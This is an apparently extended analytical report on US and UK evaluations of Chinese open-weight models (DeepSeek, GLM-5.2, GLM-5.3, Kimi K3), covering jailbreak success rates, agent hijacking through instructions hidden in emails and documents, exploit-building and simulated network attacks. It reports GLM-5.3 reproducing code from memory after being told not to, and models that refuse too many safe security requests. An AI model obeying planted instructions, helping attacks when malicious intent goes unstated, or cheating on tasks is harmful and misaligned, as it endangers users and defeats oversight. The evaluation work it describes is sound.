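The absolute rates are more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent read their email. At R1's 37% success rate, an attacker who sent three malicious messages would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one through, if each message's chance of working were independent. At the American rate of 4%, the attacker would need about 25 messages for a 64% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, as CAISI's repeated attacks on Claude showed, so both figures are probably too high. Still, a few malicious emails would put an agent running R1 at serious risk, and even the American rate is risky for an agent that reads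 hundreds of messages a week.

People remembered the hijacking result as a ratio. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions than their American counterparts (CNAS 2026). It used the present tense, but the figure was for R1-0528, which was over a year old by then, and CAISI had already evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the same summary CNAS argued for understanding the risk from Chinese AI in absolute terms. The hijacking result would have been a good case for that approach, but CNAS gave it as a ratio.

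### gpt-oss as a control

All three DeepSeek models in the evaluation were open-weight, while three of the four American ones were closed. The gap might therefore come from openness rather than from the models' Chinese origin. Perhaps any company that releases its weights ends up with weaker refusals. Only gpt-oss, which was open-weight and American, could help separate the two explanations.

NIST's headline figures combine the American models, but they still set an upper limit for gpt-oss. If the 8% jailbreak figure is a plain average of all four American models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of malicious requests, which would require GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 to have responded to none. If the average covered fewer models, the limit would be lower. TechRepublic's range of 5% to 12% would lower it to 12%, assuming the range included every American model.

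Either limit is far from 94%. If CAISI did include gpt-oss in the average, openness can't account for most of the gap. OpenAI evidently trained an open-weight model to resist a common jailbreak, and there's no technical reason DeepSeek couldn't have done the same.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models, disagrees about how well OpenAI did. He calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gives no figures. He and CAISI could both be right, since he knows more about getting round refusals than most attackers and CAISI used a common technique. His experience is a reason to doubt that gpt-oss was very secure, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek's models did so much worse against the attack CAISI used.

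One model is a weak control, and OpenAI differs from DeepSeek in more than nationality. It had more money and more experience of releasing chatbots to the public. Whether a model is open-weight or Chinese also doesn't predict the scores very well. Meta's open-weight Llama was about as easy to jailbreak as R1 in Cisco's earlier test, while gpt-oss resisted a common jailbreak fairly well. The most likely explanation is how much work each developer put into refusals, but the two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

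### Party narratives

CAISI also tested DeepSeek's models on subjects sensitive for the Chinese government, with 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations that the models answered in their own words. In the examples Cybernews gave, some questions were direct, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Others approached a subject indirectly, such as whether anyone had ever received the Nobel Peace Prize in absentia. A full answer would include Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won it while in prison. Others asked about individuals, such as Peng Shuai, the tennis player who disappeared from public view after accusing a former senior official of sexual assault.

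NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but the underlying rates were fairly low. On one set of questions, V3.1 repeated misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic. V3.1's English rate was therefore about twice that of an American model.

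A model with a low rate of misleading claims may still be censored. If it refuses to discuss Tiananmen, it withholds information without repeating any narrative, and a count of misleading claims could miss that. CAISI concluded that the models were censored as well as slanted, and that the censorship was in the models themselves. CAISI had run the downloaded weights, so no filter on a server in China could have affected the answers.

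CAISI reported these results beside the security findings because the AI Action Plan had recommended that it examine both. The government's worry is understandable, since a popular model that slants its account of Chinese politics could mislead many people. But a model's answers about Tiananmen don't indicate whether it will help someone write malware. Nothing in CAISI's results suggests that the Chinese Communist Party wanted DeepSeek's models to be easy to jailbreak, though a reader who finds both problems in one list of "shortcomings" might easily think so.

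The narrative scores are also hard to track over time. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, used a "CCP alignment score". CAISI cautioned that these scores weren't comparable with those in the DeepSeek report. CNAS wrote in 2026 that Chinese models' ideological alignment with the party was deepening with every new model, but it would have needed other evidence for this, because CAISI's first two sets of scores can't show a trend.

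### Censorship in models trained on DeepSeek's answers

Many companies use a Chinese model to build their own. In July 2026 the American company CTGT published evidence that the new model doesn't have to inherit the original's censorship. Its researchers distilled a model from one of DeepSeek's, then asked both models about politically sensitive subjects.

Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* described one answer, in which the distilled model said evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, in "internment-type facilities". The researchers concluded that models made from DeepSeek's or Moonshot's don't always follow the originals' censorship rules. According to Semafor, this undercut one of the American government's main concerns about Chinese open models.

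CTGT's result doesn't contradict CAISI's. CAISI found censorship in the original models, and people who download those models still get it. CTGT's result also doesn't necessarily apply to fine-tuning, the most common way of adapting a Chinese model, in which a developer trains the existing weights a little further. Cybernews quoted CAISI's finding that Hugging Face had more modified versions of models from the Chinese company Alibaba than of models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. Because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, any censorship in them can carry over. A distilled model is trained only on answers its developers collect from the original model, so it may not pick up the censorship of a subject such as Xinjiang if none of those answers deal with it.

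CTGT has a commercial interest in these findings. It analyses the inner workings of AI models for customers with high-risk uses, and it would have more work if those customers felt free to adopt Chinese models. Semafor noted that the findings could help American companies argue for using cheap Chinese models. But the claim is fairly easy to check, because DeepSeek's weights are public and anyone with enough computing power could repeat the exercise.

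If a distilled model can fail to inherit its teacher's political refusals, it might also not inherit safeguards such as the refusal to help with malware. This is only a guess, since CTGT's result concerned censorship, but a developer who distils any model would be wise to test the new one from scratch.

### "American vs. adversary AI"

Lutnick called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". He said it was clear that American AI "dominates", and that it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

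CAISI's own conclusions were more modest. It wrote that the growing use of these models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. According to Cybernews, it cautioned in a disclaimer that the results were preliminary, limited to specific domains and not a definitive assessment of any model. It also acknowledged that V3.1 was considerably better than its predecessor at software engineering, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek has no hope of catching up.

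Lutnick's claim about foreign AI goes well beyond the evidence. CAISI tested three models from one Chinese company, so its results don't cover other foreign models, such as French or Canadian ones. The American sample was almost as narrow, with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was missing. Google's and Meta's models were missing too. If CAISI had included a model as easy to jailbreak as Llama 3.1 had been for Cisco, the American average would have been much higher than 8%. The evaluation supports the narrower conclusion that DeepSeek's models had much weaker safeguards than some of the best American ones.

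In Congress, the report gave new support to people who already wanted to restrict DeepSeek. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped it would win bipartisan backing for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act and for later bills against AI programs that adversaries could misuse. The hijacking results support some caution, because a government agency shouldn't give a model access to its email if planted instructions can make the model send phishing messages 48% of the time. But the obvious reason to keep DeepSeek's app off officials' phones is that it sends what they type to China, and CAISI didn't test the app.

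Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, told Axios that Chinese models were easier to subvert, more likely to push Communist Party narratives and spreading fast. "It's like Huawei on steroids," he said, referring to the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment the United States has tried to keep out of its networks. The comparison works for DeepSeek's hosted service but less well for downloaded weights. A phone network depends on its supplier for updates and repairs, while a company with its own copy of V3.1 needs nothing more from DeepSeek.

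Kaushik was right that the models were spreading. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, though from a low starting point, since R1 came out only that month. A more informative comparison is with the American open-weight model that CAISI used as its baseline. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on the marketplace OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American model had received in its first month, according to TechRepublic.

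Some members of Congress came to see CAISI's tests as consumer advice. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) refers to CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and to helping researchers, developers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". This is a more sensible use of the results than declaring a winner, provided businesses check the rates for the particular model they are considering.

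### Objections to the evaluation

The most obvious criticism was of the cost comparison. CAISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, which surprised people who knew DeepSeek for its low prices. Cybernews objected that CAISI had compared only the huge V3.1 with a relatively small OpenAI model, and Hartford complained that there was no methodology behind the claim.

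CAISI compared what DeepSeek's V3.1 and GPT-5-mini cost to complete whole tasks, choosing GPT-5-mini because it performed about as well as V3.1. GPT-5-mini was significantly cheaper on 11 of the 13 performance benchmarks. Comparing the cost of whole tasks is reasonable because customers pay for finished work, whatever the model's size, and a model with a low list price can still be expensive if it needs several attempts. In 2026, however, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, which is a reason not to treat any of the 2025 findings as permanent facts about Chinese AI.

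Another complaint was that CAISI had tested older DeepSeek models. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* described the omission of V3.2, DeepSeek's new release, as crucial. But an evaluation with 19 benchmarks takes time, and a tester who always waited for the latest version would never publish. There is also little reason to think V3.2 would have scored much better on safeguards. CAISI found V3.1 less secure than R1-0528, even though V3.1 was newer and more capable, so DeepSeek's models weren't reliably getting safer with each release.

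Hartford made the broadest attack on the evaluation, which he called "a political hit piece disguised as science". He has an interest in the matter, which he discloses to his readers: he makes models without refusals and thinks users should have them. Some of his objections are still good. He pointed out that outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks, and that CAISI looked for Chinese bias in American models but not for American bias. CAISI's 190 questions were all about China, so they could not have detected evasiveness about American history.

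The private benchmarks are easier to defend. If a developer can see the questions in advance, its model may learn the answers during training, so testers have to keep some questions secret. The jailbreak result doesn't depend much on secrecy. TechRepublic reported that the jailbreak prompts were public, and both DeepSeek and other researchers had already found R1 easy to jailbreak.

Hartford also wrote that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models. This is wrong, since gpt-oss was one of the four American models, but he had a point about the absence of Llama and the French company Mistral's models. With several open models from different countries, CAISI could have reported how much of the gap was due to DeepSeek in particular. He also wanted older American models in the comparison, to show how easy GPT-3 had been to jailbreak in 2020. That would be useless to someone choosing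 a model in 2025, but it might have shown whether DeepSeek was careless or simply at an earlier stage, which matters to anyone trying to predict what Chinese developers will do next.

Hartford agreed with CAISI's central finding that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than American models with heavy safety training. He attributed this to DeepSeek having spent less on such training, which he called a resource issue. People worried about DeepSeek had been saying more or less the same thing. If safety training costs money and DeepSeek economised on it, then weak refusals were a choice that DeepSeek could reverse by spending more.

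He mainly accused NIST of deliberately blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends a user's words to servers in China, and the downloaded weights, which send no data anywhere. He was right that the difference is important and that CAISI had presented no evidence of spyware or backdoors in the weights. NIST hadn't claimed in its announcement that there were any, though Lutnick's talk of "adversary AI" would have led many people to assume so.

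Hartford invited sceptics to run a DeepSeek model on their own computer and see that their network monitor recorded no traffic. That is a fair test for spyware in a chatbot, but it wouldn't detect the problem CAISI found with agents, because an agent needs tools that reach the outside world, such as an email account. If a stranger's message gets the agent to send out the user's login code, the code leaves through the user's own email, even if the model runs locally.

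## GLM-5.2 in 2026: two evaluations that reached different pictures

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that it refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. The two results may be compatible, because CAISI also gave the model some hacking tasks without mentioning any malicious purpose, and the model refused none of those.

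Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange. By mid-July investors valued it at about $65 billion, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million. Z.ai published scores for GLM-5.2's coding but none for its cyber skills, refusals or resistance to hijacking, so most of what is known about the model's safeguards comes from outsiders.

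After GLM-5.2's release, prominent people in Silicon Valley praised it for matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Days later, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. CAISI was less impressed with GLM-5.2 and put its cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6, released in February. UK AISI found the same on some of its own tests.

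### Requests that state a malicious purpose

CAISI tested cyber refusals with 30 single-message requests. They covered ideas for attacks, sabotage, ways round common defences and the development of *exploits*, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw in software. Many hacking tasks are *dual-use*, meaning that both defenders and attackers have reasons to do them, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose.

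CAISI sent the requests in plain form and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against each model. This was probably a harder test than DeepSeek's models had faced in 2025, when NIST mentioned only one common technique. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak.

CAISI also checked how much useful material the answers contained, which NIST's announcement about DeepSeek had left unclear. For each request, it listed relevant keywords and measured what share of them appeared in the answer. The best jailbreak tended to lower that share for GLM-5.2.

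A jailbreak that disguises a request can make the answer less useful, because the model may go along with the disguise but leave out the substance. If a reader asks for a poem in which the murderer in a detective novel confesses, the chatbot might write the poem without naming the murderer. A tester who counted only whether the model replied would call that a success, even though the reader still wouldn't know who the murderer was.

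As with the DeepSeek models, CAISI used only public jailbreaks, so this result doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would hold up against an attack designed specifically for it. With only 30 requests, the test also can't reliably distinguish a model that complied with two from one that complied with four.

### Ten exploits and no refusals

CAISI then tested whether the model would do an attacker's work, using ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Each task concerns a real flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a version of V8 with the flaw, along with the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

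The model worked as an agent, with tools and up to 300 turns per task. CAISI counted how many turns each model completed before it refused to continue or a filter blocked it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

The test had only ten tasks, all involving one piece of software. A model that randomly refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about one time in eighteen. But GLM-5.2 also never stopped partway through a task, even after it was clear what the work was leading to.

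The exploits could still have been useful to a criminal even though fixes existed, since people often put off updating their browsers. But companies also pay security researchers to write exploits, because a working one is the best proof that a flaw is serious. CAISI's tasks gave the model no obvious sign of whether the user was a criminal or a researcher.

### Wording and activity

A model can refuse most malicious cyber requests and still build exploits if its refusals depend on how the user describes the work. Suppose one person asks for a program that breaks into a browser and says he wants to empty strangers' bank accounts, while another asks for the same program without giving a reason. A model that reacts to the wording of a request will refuse only the first. To refuse both, it would have to react to the activity itself.

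CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyberattacks when the request has no "overtly malicious framing".

That is probably correct, but CAISI changed both the wording and the type of task at once. The requests that GLM-5.2 refused were single, openly malicious questions, while the tasks it carried out were long, neutrally worded jobs that used tools. The table shows the combinations CAISI tried.

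| | Single question | Long task with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious purpose stated | GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests | not tested |
| No malicious purpose stated | not tested | GLM-5.2 refused none of 10 tasks |

Perhaps the length of the task mattered more than the wording. Most steps in building an exploit look like ordinary programming, so a model that would refuse to write the whole exploit in one answer might still complete each step. A tester could separate the two explanations by repeating the ten exploit tasks with a criminal purpose stated at the start. If GLM-5.2 then refused, the wording would be the cause, but if it carried on, its safeguards would be weak for agentic work in general, which would be worse.

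An attacker can easily avoid the refusals by leaving out his reasons, which takes no jailbreak or technical skill. Refusals that depend on wording can still stop people who phrase their requests carelessly, but someone capable of using a browser exploit probably knows not to mention a malicious purpose.

CAISI described its refusal results as a lower bound on misuse, because users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. They would have little need to do that for exploit development, which GLM-5.2 didn't refuse.

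### Sensitive questions about biology

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, and in more detail. But it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Public jailbreaks often made its biology answers less detailed, as they had with its answers to cyber requests.

In early 2025, Amodei complained that a DeepSeek model had no blocks against generating information about bioweapons. That complaint therefore doesn't seem to apply to GLM-5.2, which had some blocks, though they were weaker than those of American models.

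It's less clear how many of these questions a model should refuse. CAISI described the cyber requests as having a clearly stated malicious purpose, but it called the biology questions only "sensitive", and a vaccine researcher might reasonably ask a sensitive question about a virus. If the set included questions like that, a few of GLM-5.2's extra answers may have been harmless, and a few of the American models' refusals may have been unnecessary. CAISI kept the questions private, which is sensible given the subject but leaves outsiders unable to judge.

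The benchmark also measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so an answer could contain all the expected keywords and still describe a procedure that would fail. The results are good evidence that GLM-5.2 was more willing than the American models to discuss sensitive biology, but they don't measure uplift.

The comparison with American models was also uneven, because CAISI tested those with their developers' filters on, including some designed for particular dangerous subjects. GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models ran without filters, as they would for someone who had downloaded them. The comparison fairly shows what a Claude customer and a person with a copy of GLM-5.2 could each obtain. It doesn't show how much better the American companies were at training the models themselves to refuse, because a filter may have blocked some questions that Claude would have answered. The comparison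 between GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models doesn't have this problem.

### Resistance to hijacking

GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking. CAISI had it work in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in made-up emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI combined four malicious tasks with these three hiding places and, for each combination, used the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks. None of the selected attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

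CAISI picked the best attack on one set of scenarios and then measured its success on another. If a tester instead tries 31 attacks on a single set and reports only the best score, that score may be partly due to luck. A real attacker might similarly practise on his own copy of a model before attacking a victim.

Attacks tailored to the model were more successful. CAISI used software that writes an attack, tries it and keeps searching for better ones, and ran the search five times against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones, which again had their filters on. The test used a single malicious task and a single hiding place, so it's weak evidence for ranking models. CAISI was rightly cautious and wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

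A company that wants an agent to handle its email should care much more about the hijacking result than about whether GLM-5.2 will write exploits for strangers. A government worried about cyberattacks has the opposite priorities, since it gains little if a criminal's agent is hard to hijack. CAISI accurately described the model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed", but readers need the separate test results to know whether the good or the bad half matters to them.

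### What changed after the DeepSeek evaluation

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and no public attack hijacked it. In the 2025 evaluation, by contrast, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. CAISI's 2025 results for OpenAI's gpt-oss had already suggested that an open-weight model could resist a common jailbreak, and GLM-5.2 showed that a Chinese developer could release such a model too.

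This fits the explanation that safeguards depend mostly on the developer's effort. It fits less well with Lehane's idea that lax refusals reflect the Chinese Communist Party's attitudes, since Z.ai and DeepSeek operate under the same party.

Another possible explanation is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on answers from American models, and it picked up some of their refusals as well as their skills. Graphistry, a company that had tested GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity work, suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). That accusation is unproven, and the effect on refusals is speculation. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

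The two evaluations do not establish a trend, because CAISI used different requests, different jailbreaks and a different hijacking benchmark, which means the scores are not directly comparable. Nor had Chinese developers all improved together, since GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, which were also 2026 models.

The exploit tasks also make the 2025 results look incomplete, because CAISI had tested DeepSeek's refusals mainly with overtly malicious requests. A model could refuse nearly all of those and still help with the same crimes when the request didn't sound malicious. If CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 only with overtly malicious requests, it would have reported that the model was fairly safe.

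### SaferAI's result

In SaferAI's tests, by contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which drew on a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but Opus 4.7 refused to do a cyber benchmark, so SaferAI can't have got a complete cyber score for it. CAISI avoided this problem in its capability tests by using American models with their system-level safeguards off. Testers without that access can't tell how dangerous Claude would be if it didn't refuse.

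SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told TechCrunch that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". He meant that the most capable model isn't necessarily the most dangerous, because safeguards matter too. An attacker may well find a somewhat weaker model that does whatever he asks more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

But Claude was a demanding standard of comparison. The Next Web gave no refusal count for GPT-5.5. It also said that Far.ai, another nonprofit, had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Far.ai's results concern disguised requests, while SaferAI measured refusals of the tasks it set, so the jailbreaks don't show that Grok or Gemini would have done SaferAI's tasks. But they are a reason not to assume that every American model would have behaved like Claude. xAI and Google can at least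 patch their hosted models, while Z.ai can't recall copies of GLM-5.2.

### Why SaferAI and CAISI differed

Most of the difference in the cyber results probably comes from the tasks. SaferAI recorded no refusals, and neither did CAISI on its exploit tasks. CAISI saw refusals only when its requests stated a malicious purpose, and SaferAI's tasks seem to have been tests of skill, which normally ask for a result without giving a motive. If so, the two testers got the same result for GLM-5.2 where they tested the same thing.

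In biology, grading may account for much of the gap. CAISI counted how often an answer was "fully compliant", while the published summary of SaferAI's result counts refusals. A partial answer, or one that hedges and leaves out the most important step, is neither a refusal nor full compliance. GLM-5.2 could therefore have zero refusals in SaferAI's test and a compliance rate well below 100% in CAISI's, even on identical questions. The questions probably differed too, and SaferAI's dual-use tasks may have been milder than CAISI's sensitive ones.

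How the testers accessed the model probably explains little of the difference. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, in a compressed version that Z.ai seems to use for its customers. It checked the setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It warned that tests through Z.ai's service could give different results, especially for safeguards. But a filter on that service could only add refusals to the model's own. If SaferAI sent its tasks through the public service, it should have seen at least as many refusals as CAISI would have seen on the same tasks. A count of zero refusals would then mean that whatever filter Z.ai was running let this kind of work through.

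A fairly cheap experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would send CAISI's 30 requests to Z.ai's public service. They would give SaferAI's tasks to the downloaded model twice, once unchanged and once with a malicious purpose added. One grader would score all the answers. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that GLM-5.2 refuses people who say they are criminals and helps most others with offensive hacking.

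### The cost of refusing the activity

Claude did far better than GLM-5.2 on SaferAI's measure, but a model that refuses an activity also refuses the people who do it for good reasons. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 was the Chinese model that Hugging Face turned to after the attack on its systems. It was useful to Hugging Face because of the same willingness that SaferAI counted against it.

Some evidence suggests that this problem is general. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten leading models, both open and closed, on applications with known flaws. In three stages of increasing risk, the models were asked to analyse an application's security, produce a proof of concept showing that a flaw was real, and build an exploit. The models that most consistently refused risky requests also refused too many safe ones. Two closed models complied with some unsafe requests, but they were bad at telling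 low-risk proofs of concept from high-risk ones.

Refusing more activities isn't always an improvement. A model that refused every security question would get a perfect score on a test like SaferAI's, but defenders would have to find help elsewhere. A good benchmark needs safe requests as well as dangerous ones, so that a developer can't score well just by making the model refuse more. CAISI's cyber test had only requests that a model should refuse.

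Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that open models help defenders, because a system that stops one attack can then fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both have a point, and refusal rates don't show which of them is right. Hugging Face employs people who can run a large model on their own servers during an emergency, which few hospitals could do. A hospital would probably benefit more if criminals had a harder time getting exploits.

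Developers can partly avoid this dilemma by hosting the model themselves, which lets them check customers' identities, give security researchers wider access and keep strict refusals for everyone else. Once anyone can download the model, the developer can no longer check whether a user works for a hospital's security team or a gang.

### Z.ai's next model

Z.ai tried this approach briefly with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Until then, only selected security partners would get access, through a tiered programme, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had deliberately trained these skills by having the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

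The delay doesn't seem to have changed how the model responded to offensive cyber work. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also found the model's safeguards easy to get round.

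Z.ai had said that it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks. Irregular's result is compatible with this, because a model can reject tasks that sound malicious but accept the same work when it sounds like a security exercise, as GLM-5.2 apparently did. But the result suggests that Z.ai spent the extra two weeks on something other than teaching the model to recognise an attack.

In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing computer code from memory after being told not to. Pogorelec (2026) called this cheating in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Nobody had asked the model to cheat, so stronger refusals of malicious requests would not have prevented it.

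## Kimi K3 in 2026: the joint British and American assessment

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2. It planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so at first people could use K3 only as a hosted service. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's hacking skills during that first week and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that K3 was far behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

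By then K3 had already caused considerable alarm. In blind tests run by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the parts of a website that users see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A day later, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The two institutes asked a narrower question, because a model that excels at web design may still be mediocre at breaking into networks.

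### Four days before the weights

A test result is more useful before an open release than after, because the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or keep the weights private. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that the developer has much less control once the weights are widely distributed.

The institutes couldn't make Moonshot act, since neither has authority over a company in Beijing. UK AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI on their safeguards, but those arrangements are voluntary, and the K3 assessment mentions no similar arrangement with Moonshot. Moonshot released the weights as promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Its licence requires some large businesses to negotiate terms or display the model's name, but this is unlikely to deter ransomware gangs. A delay was conceivable for a Chinese developer,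 since Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks the following month, and Moonshot itself later removed hacking material from the training of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro.

The institutes had a better chance of influencing the companies that would host K3 next. One expert interviewed for Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected major platforms such as Databricks to offer the model once its weights were out. Even heavily compressed, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people who want K3 will therefore rely on a host, and each host has to decide whether to add its own filters. The assessment gave those companies a reason to add them. A well-funded criminal group could still rent the hardware and run K3 without filters.

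It also gave network defenders some warning. In a study published earlier that July, UK AISI had estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quoted the institute's conclusion that defenders had "a short window to prepare" before others could get today's best hacking skills without the same safeguards. Four days is too short to secure much, but defenders who know roughly what K3 can do can at least decide what to fix first.

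### Building exploits

CAISI had used ten tasks from ExploitBench to see whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to build browser exploits. For K3, the institutes used all 41 tasks and measured how far the model got. According to TechInformed, the benchmark gives credit for partial progress across 16 capabilities. A model gets some credit for reaching the faulty code and more for making it crash or for reading and changing memory it shouldn't be able to access. The highest level is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

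The table gives the results of this test and of a simulated attack on a company network. The decimals and GLM-5.2's code-execution result come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
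| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3's deficit against the American models is far too large to be due to chance. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. If the scores were simple counts of solved tasks, K3 would have solved about 13 and GLM-5.2 about ten, and two equally good models could easily differ by three. Partial credit makes the scores more precise, and K3 also did better in the network attack, so it was probably better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

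K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 tasks, but it may still be capable of it occasionally. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. Even so, K3 clearly performed far below the American models, which succeeded on about half.

The Decoder suggested that K3 might be weak at hacking because Moonshot copied a model whose answers on the subject were restricted. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would have taught K3 a lot about programming but little about exploits. If this is right, system-level safeguards on an American model also limited what a Chinese one could learn from it. But the explanation assumes that the accusation is true, which some experts doubt, according to Semafor's *It’s time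 to learn to live with open-source AI*.

### Attacking a simulated company

The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and finally taking data out. The institutes estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

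K3 reached step 17 on average, about half the steps in the attack, but TechInformed noted that the later steps take longer and require more specialised knowledge. The average includes the one attempt in which K3 reached step 32, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15.

The institutes concluded from the complete attack that K3 is "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

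Even a 10% success rate could be useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs. If he attacked ten networks like this one and the outcomes were independent, he would have about a 65% chance of getting all the way through at least one.

Real networks would usually be harder to attack. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path from the first step to the last. At a company with a competent security team, K3 might well have set off an alarm long before step 15. A dental practice with an old, unmonitored server is much closer to the simulation.

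### What the safeguards finding covers

The institutes wrote that K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". They didn't report a refusal rate or how they had worded the tasks. They also reported no tests of openly malicious requests, jailbreaks, agent hijacking or biology, all of which CAISI had included when it called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed.

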